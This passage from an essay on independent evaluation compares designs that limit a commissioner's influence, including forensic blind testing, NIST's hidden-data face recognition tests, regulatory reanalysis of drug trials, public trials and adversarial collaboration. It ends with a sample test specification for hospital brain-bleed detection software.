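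Like any customer that commissions an evaluation, the defence controlled the scope of the work it paid for. A lawyer may have little reason to order a thorough search for flaws, because a program will look more reliable to a jury if the search finds none. If an expert finds nothing, the lawyer can choose not to call that expert. Experts may also lean towards the side that hired them, as forensic psychologists did when researchers misled them about which side they were working for.

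The defence also has limited time and money. Lerer argued that a defendant's review of the code could never replace full independent testing, which software engineers expect for systems whose failure could seriously harm someone. A supplier can spread the cost of that testing over all its customers, but a defendant has to fund it for a single case.

A neutral body might have more money and less reason to exaggerate, but Abebe and colleagues doubt it would be as good at adversarial testing. It would assess a method in general, while the defence has a duty to look for weaknesses that matter to one defendant. They suggest that governments pay for technical staff in public defenders' offices, and cite the digital forensics unit at New York's Legal Aid Society as a model. These staff would still be on the defendant's side, but could reuse tests and samples across cases.

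## Evaluation designs that limit the commissioner's influence

Most reforms of evaluation take only one or two decisions away from the commissioner. Adversarial testing can be partial in the same way, since a defence lawyer who chooses hard tests for DNA software also chooses whether a jury hears the results. In Gujarat, random assignment, central payment and back-checks stopped factories from picking and rewarding lenient auditors. Pre-registration makes it harder to switch metrics or hide a trial. Other designs remove the commissioner's control over the test conditions, test data, analysis, choice of comparator or interpretation of the results.

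### Blind tests in ordinary casework

People who know they are being tested may take extra care or avoid risky answers. In 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory independent of the police, began adding disguised tests to its casework. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe the program in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*.

The laboratory's quality division, which is separate from the analysts, invents a case with a name from a fake-name website and an address from an online map. It gets a genuine case number from the police records system and takes the evidence to the police property room for the usual barcode. Several officers let the division request analyses in their names. The division tells the officer whose name it uses about the test, so that a puzzled reply to an analyst's question doesn't reveal it. For firearms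 tests, the staff often fire guns that the police were about to destroy. They can mark the bullets in ultraviolet ink, which the examiner can't see, to track which gun fired each one.

Analysts still sometimes recognise tests from small details. Some spotted them because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. Two analysts who sat near each other realised they had the same drug sample. One firearms examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly suspected a test, although she had never handled that gun. An analyst who correctly reports a test gets a Starbucks gift card, and one who reports a real case as a test pays $1.

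By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 861 of these disguised cases and identified 51 (6%) as tests. They spotted 11% of the drug tests and three of the 25 firearms tests. The true figures could be higher because analysts may not report every suspicion, though the gift card gives them a reason to.

The laboratory judged every result satisfactory, but two of the tests led it to change its procedures. In one, an analyst captured only part of the text messages on a phone. In the other, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box for fingerprint work on a drug package. An ordinary proficiency test, which arrives with its own paperwork and goes straight to an analyst, would probably not reveal the second mistake.

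Evidence that blinding changes error rates is older and more limited. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 US study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on announced ones.

Supplies for the blind tests cost about $30,000 in 2018, nearly all of it for blood samples, compared with about $28,000 for the proficiency tests the laboratory bought that year. Hundl and colleagues think such a programme also needs at least two full-time staff. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* notes that Houston managed without a substantial budget increase, but that smaller laboratories without a quality division would find the programme hard to copy.

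### What Houston's firearms tests found

*Blind testing in firearms* gives the results of 51 disguised cases from December 2015 to June 2021. Eleven examiners made no false identifications in 143 comparisons of items from different guns, and no false eliminations in 386 comparisons of items from the same gun. They answered "inconclusive" in 74% of the different-gun comparisons and 31% of the same-gun ones.

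There were too few comparisons to confirm the error rates of under 1% that courts hear about. With no false identifications in 143 comparisons, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. Only 37 of those comparisons produced a conclusive answer, and counting only those, the rate could be as high as 8%. Even these limits are too low, because the same bullet often appeared in several comparisons. Two examiners also had to agree on each answer, so the results reflect the laboratory's whole process more than any one examiner's skill.

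Houston's examiners answered "inconclusive" on bullets more often than the volunteers in the FBI/Ames study, who knew they were taking a test. The rates were 57% in Houston and 20.5% in the FBI/Ames study for same-gun bullets, and 82% and 65.5% for different-gun bullets. Because Houston deliberately used difficult samples, including bullets from Glock pistols that leave poor marks, the comparison is only weak evidence against the idea that examiners say "inconclusive" more often when they know they are being tested.

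A more useful comparison comes from within Houston, where Nicholas Scurich and several of the laboratory's staff in 2025 compared tests that examiners had recognized as tests with those they hadn't. Undark reported in March 2026 that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they knew they were being tested. Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, wrote that the finding "refutes the validity of the entire enterprise of the black-box studies".

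One laboratory, where only three of the 11 examiners spotted a test, provides far too little evidence to conclude that examiners change their behaviour when they spot one. The tests they spotted also weren't a random sample. An old gun from the laboratory's own collection might be easier to recognise and also leave poorer marks, which would produce the same pattern without any change in behaviour. Peter Stout, who runs the laboratory and co-wrote the analysis, warns that it may not apply to other examiners, and the journal has opened an investigation after complaints about the paper. The laboratory could get a much clearer answer by randomly choosing which mock cases to announce.

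Blinding also leaves the laboratory with a lot of control. The firearms managers prepare the evidence, decide what answer to expect and judge the result. They accept "inconclusive" if they consider it technically sound. A manager who wanted a perfect record could use easier samples. The blind DNA tests that Hundl and colleagues describe used DNA from one person at a time, so they provide no evidence about mixtures. An outside body could prepare the samples and judge the results instead, but it would still need the police to help disguise the samples.

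### Public tests with hidden data

Developers who enter NIST's face recognition tests do not control the photographs or the scoring. The *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) run continuously and are free and open to developers worldwide. Entrants must accept that NIST will publish the results under their names.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes NIST's procedure. The supplier sends NIST finished software and need not reveal how it works. NIST runs it on a few sample pictures to check that it gives the same output as on the supplier's computers, then tests it on photographs the supplier has never seen. NIST provides no training images, and the software may not learn from the test photographs or contact an outside server. If it tries to contact one, NIST stops all of the supplier's tests, deletes the supplier's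 reports and may announce the violation. Rules like these would have prevented OpenAI's access to most of the FrontierMath problems and solutions.

Suppliers take part in NIST's facial recognition tests because many buyers expect or require a NIST result, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*. A supplier that dislikes its results therefore can't easily switch to another evaluator, which gives NIST a freedom that paid evaluators lack.

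NIST can also ask questions that suppliers might prefer to avoid. In 2019 it compared the performance of nearly 200 algorithms across demographic groups, using more than 18 million images of over 8 million people. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms gave false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and Black faces as for white ones, though the gap varied widely between algorithms.

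A supplier that expects to do poorly can choose not to take part. In a related fingerprint test, a supplier can withdraw without a public record only until NIST receives its software. METR's assessment of four AI companies let them withdraw much later in the process.

### Tuning to the test and using the product elsewhere

Scores can leak information about hidden test data, because a supplier that submits many versions learns which changes help and can keep the version that did best. To slow this leak, NIST accepts at most one submission from each supplier every four months for its main tests.

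A large hidden test set also leaves little room for luck, even when a supplier submits many versions. Suppose a supplier submits 15 versions that all have a true error rate of 1%, and their errors are independent. On a test of 10,000 comparisons, the best version would typically score about 0.83% by luck alone. On a million comparisons, it would score about 0.98%.

A supplier can also make real improvements that apply only to the kinds of photograph NIST uses. In March 2026, one algorithm ranked fourth on mugshots but fourteenth on another type of image, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. A supplier that enters enough categories can usually find a good result to advertise. In August 2026, the supplier Idemia announced that it had ranked first in every mugshot search scenario. ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements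 in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026) points out that the mugshot and visa tests use different image conditions.

Police forces still need field trials like the Metropolitan Police's, because NIST can't test a force's cameras, watchlist, threshold or staff, and the mugshots and visa photographs it uses don't look much like a crowd filmed from a police van. A buyer should also check that the version on sale is the one NIST tested, since a supplier may submit its most accurate software and sell a faster version.

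Relying on one public body also has a practical weakness. NIST paused its face and iris tests in August 2025 to upgrade its systems, as Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported. A new product that arrived during the pause would have had no independent score.

### Regulators who redo the analysis

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must send the FDA its data on individual patients as well as its conclusions. FDA statisticians then rerun the main analyses and try others. Reanalyzing the data costs less than running a new trial, and it can lead to a different conclusion.

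Doctors hoped, for example, that celecoxib (Celebrex) would cause fewer stomach ulcers than common painkillers such as ibuprofen. Its maker, Pharmacia, paid for the CLASS study, in which about 8,000 arthritis patients took celecoxib, ibuprofen or another older painkiller, diclofenac. The paper, published in a leading medical journal in 2000, reported fewer ulcers and ulcer complications on celecoxib after six months.

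The paper didn't mention that CLASS combined two trials that both ran for longer than six months. FDA reviewers had the complete data. Over the full period, celecoxib had no significant advantage on serious ulcer complications, the main outcome in the original plan. Most of the complications in the later months occurred in patients on celecoxib. The FDA kept the standard stomach warning on the label, and doctors could find the reasons in its published review.

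The investigators had a reason for stopping their analysis at six months. Many patients had dropped out by then, and patients with stomach trouble were leaving the diclofenac group especially fast, so those who remained in each group were no longer comparable. This also makes the full-period result less reliable. Even so, the investigators should have published both analyses, especially since the shorter one favoured the sponsor.

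In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether the health service should pay for a new drug. The company submits evidence and an economic model, and NICE sends both to an external assessment group, usually a university team working under a public contract. The group looks for errors and reruns the model with assumptions it finds more plausible.

A single assumption can decide the result. Suppose a drug costs £20,000 more per patient than the current treatment, and the company's model predicts that it adds one year of life in full health, so the cost is £20,000 per healthy year. If the trial lasted only two years, the company must have assumed that the benefit continued afterwards. The assessment group might assume that it fades, which could halve the gain and double the cost to £40,000 per healthy year. NICE might then reject a drug it would have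 accepted on the company's figure, even though both estimates are based on the same trial.

Reanalysis can't fix a trial that used the wrong comparator or enrolled the wrong patients, because reviewers have only the data the company collected. Their own agency can also overrule them. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, although its statistical reviewer had found the evidence of benefit insufficient. Drug companies also pay a large part of the FDA's review budget through fees. The fees don't depend on approval, but the agency has to negotiate them with the industry every few years.

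A deployer could use the same method by requiring bidders to hand over case-level results. With a row for each alert or comparison, an outsider can apply a different threshold or count unclear cases differently.

### Publicly funded drug trials

Public funders can run trials that companies have avoided. The US National Institute of Mental Health spent about $43 million on CATIE, which compared four of the newer antipsychotics with perphenazine, a cheap drug from the 1950s, in almost 1,500 people with schizophrenia.

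The researchers' main outcome was how long patients stayed on a drug before stopping for any reason. This covers both drugs that don't work and drugs whose side effects patients can't tolerate. Within 18 months, 64% had stopped olanzapine, 74% risperidone, 75% perphenazine, 79% ziprasidone and 82% quetiapine. Patients stayed on olanzapine longest, but it caused the most weight gain. Perphenazine, the old drug, did about as well as the other three.

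These results, published in 2005, were much less favorable to the newer drugs than those of many industry trials. One likely reason is that the study compared them with a moderate dose of perphenazine, which was harder to outperform than the haloperidol companies had often used. Haloperidol is particularly likely to cause stiffness and tremors, and companies had sometimes tested against high doses of it.

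Defenders of the other new drugs objected that CATIE allowed olanzapine at up to 30 mg a day, above the usual maximum of 20 mg, while the doses of risperidone were modest. Heres and colleagues had found this kind of advantage in company trials, so the objection deserves to be taken seriously. It is less persuasive from the manufacturers, because each had supplied its drug and advised the researchers on using it. Critics also objected, on behalf of the newer drugs as a group, that the researchers didn't give perphenazine to patients who already had tardive dyskinesia, a lasting movement disorder that older drugs can cause, and that 18 months may be too short for new cases to show up.

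ALLHAT, a much larger trial of blood pressure drugs, had a similar result. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute led the trial, in which more than 33,000 patients took either chlorthalidone, an old and very cheap diuretic, or one of two newer drugs, amlodipine and lisinopril. About 11% of each group had a heart attack or died of heart disease within six years. But 10.2% of patients on amlodipine and 8.7% on lisinopril developed heart failure, compared with 7.7% on the diuretic.

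A fourth drug, doxazosin, had looked promising in shorter studies because it lowered blood pressure and slightly improved cholesterol. The researchers stopped that part of the trial early, in 2000, when they found that patients taking it developed heart failure about twice as often as those taking the diuretic. Trials that measured only blood pressure would probably have missed the difference in heart failure.

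Pfizer sold both amlodipine and doxazosin and had contributed money to ALLHAT, so even this trial was not entirely publicly funded. After the main results came out in 2002, the company correctly stressed that amlodipine had matched the diuretic on the main outcome. Other critics argued that doctors may have mistaken swollen ankles, a common side effect of amlodipine, for heart failure. They also pointed out that the trial's rules kept patients on lisinopril from adding a diuretic, as they normally would, and that these patients ended up with slightly higher blood pressure. More patients on the diuretic developed diabetes. These points don't show that the newer drugs were clearly better, but they make the ranking of the drugs less certain than the headline result suggested.

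ALLHAT took eight years and cost more than $100 million. An AI supplier might replace its model a dozen times in that time, whereas a drug stays the same. Public trials of AI products would need to be much smaller and faster, or address a question whose answer changes slowly, such as whether using any drafting tool helps police officers write better reports.

### Opponents who design the test together

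In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together, often with a neutral referee, and publish the results jointly. They write down beforehand what each possible result would mean, because even a fair trial can end with each side explaining the result away.

An early example comes from the psychology of work. Miriam Erez had found that people did better when they helped set their own goals, while Gary Latham had found that goals set by someone else worked just as well. In the 1980s they planned a series of experiments together, with Edwin Locke, a colleague they both trusted, as referee.

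Before running their joint experiments, Erez and Latham went through their old procedures line by line. Erez's experimenters had told people their goals without explaining them, while Latham's had given reasons. The joint experiments, published in 1988, showed that this difference accounted for much of the disagreement. When the experimenter gave a reason, assigned goals worked about as well as shared ones. Both researchers had reported their results correctly, and neither would have found the cause by repeating their own method.

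Epic and the Michigan researchers might have avoided a dispute by agreeing on a definition of sepsis before anyone calculated the model's accuracy.

The method doesn't always settle the dispute. In a project that published its main results in 2025, supporters of two rival theories of consciousness agreed on predictions about brain activity, and other laboratories tested them on 256 people. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories. Neither side gave up its theory, and they still disagreed about how much the failed predictions mattered. Agreeing in advance was still useful to outsiders, who could see which predictions had failed.

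The main drawback of having opponents agree on a test is the time it takes, as they may negotiate for months. They can also settle on a test that neither of them is likely to fail. For product evaluations, it is also hard to choose the opponents. A supplier and a police force may argue about price and still both want the product to look good. People with a real reason to object, such as defendants or their lawyers, would need to take part in the negotiations.

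### Which decisions each design protects

| Design | What it takes out of the commissioner's hands | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central payment and back-checks | Choice and pay of the evaluator | Test conditions, metrics, scope, publication |
| Pre-registration | Later changes to metrics; hiding registered studies | Evaluator, test conditions, the original metrics and scope |
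| Embedded AI assessors | Some of the scope and publication | Choice of evaluator, limits on access, redactions |
| Blind tests | Chance for staff to behave differently when tested | Difficulty of samples, scoring, scope, publication |
| Public tests with hidden data | Evaluator, test data, metrics, publication | Whether to enter; fit with local conditions; the threshold used |
| Regulators' reanalysis | Metrics and analysis; some of publication | Comparator, patients, test conditions |
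| Publicly funded head-to-head trials | Evaluator, comparator, metrics, scope, publication | The funder's own preferences; products that change quickly |
| Adversarial collaboration | Metrics and interpretation; some test conditions | Who counts as an opponent; people left out of the agreement |

No row covers everything, so a deployer has to combine several designs.

### A specification for a hospital

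Suppose a hospital group wants software that looks for bleeding on brain scans and moves urgent cases to the top of the radiologists' queue. It could put these terms in the invitation to bid:

1. The hospital registers the plan publicly before it sees any bids. The plan names the kinds of scan and patient the software will handle, and says that the comparator is the current queue.
2. The regional health authority draws lots among three qualified university teams with no ties to the bidders. It pays the winner a flat fee from money that the hospital deposits in advance.
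3. The evaluators draw 4,000 scans at random from the past year and remove the patients' names. Each supplier submits its software once. It runs on the hospital's computers without an internet connection.
4. Two radiologists read every scan without seeing the software's answer, and a third settles disagreements. The evaluators calculate the results twice, counting any scans that remain unclear first as bleeds and then as normal.
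5. To pass, the software must catch enough bleeds for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to reach 90%. It may wrongly flag no more than 8% of the other scans.
6. A separate tester gets ten days to make the software fail, and reports every attempt. The evaluators then search the past year's scans to estimate how common each failure would be.
7. Software that passes goes into a three-month trial. A random draw decides each morning whether radiologists see its alerts that day. The evaluators use the computer's timestamps to measure how long patients with bleeds wait, and how much longer everyone else does.
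8. Before the trial, the supplier and a radiologist who opposes the purchase sign a page saying what result would change their minds.
9. After every software update, the hospital sends 300 old scans through the live system under new case numbers. Their results go to the evaluators and stay out of the radiologists' queue.
10. The evaluators publish all the counts within 60 days of each stage, even if the hospital cancels the purchase. The supplier gets 14 days to point out factual errors and can add a reply, but it can't delay or delete anything.

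The hospital can work out in advance how hard the fifth condition is to meet. If 400 of the 4,000 scans show bleeding, the software has to catch about 372 of them to pass. Software that really catches 95% of bleeds would pass about 97% of the time. Software that catches 91% would pass about 10% of the time, and software that catches 88% would almost never pass. A pass is therefore about 10 times as likely for the 95% product as for the 91% product.

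The random sample would be too small for some groups. If only 40 of the bleeds were in patients who had recently had brain surgery, and the software caught 38, its true rate for those patients could be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. If the hospital cares about that group, it should add more scans from those patients and report the results separately.

The hospital still writes the question and sets the pass mark, so a determined administrator could make the test easy. Registering the plan gives radiologists and patients' groups a chance to object before the test starts. The full specification would be expensive for one small hospital. Several hospitals could share the evaluators and the tester, but each should keep its own sample of scans, since the software may work well on one hospital's machines and badly on another's. If money is very short, I would cut the other expensive parts before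 the live trial. I would always keep the hidden scans and the promise to publish, because both cost little and are hard to add once the results are in.
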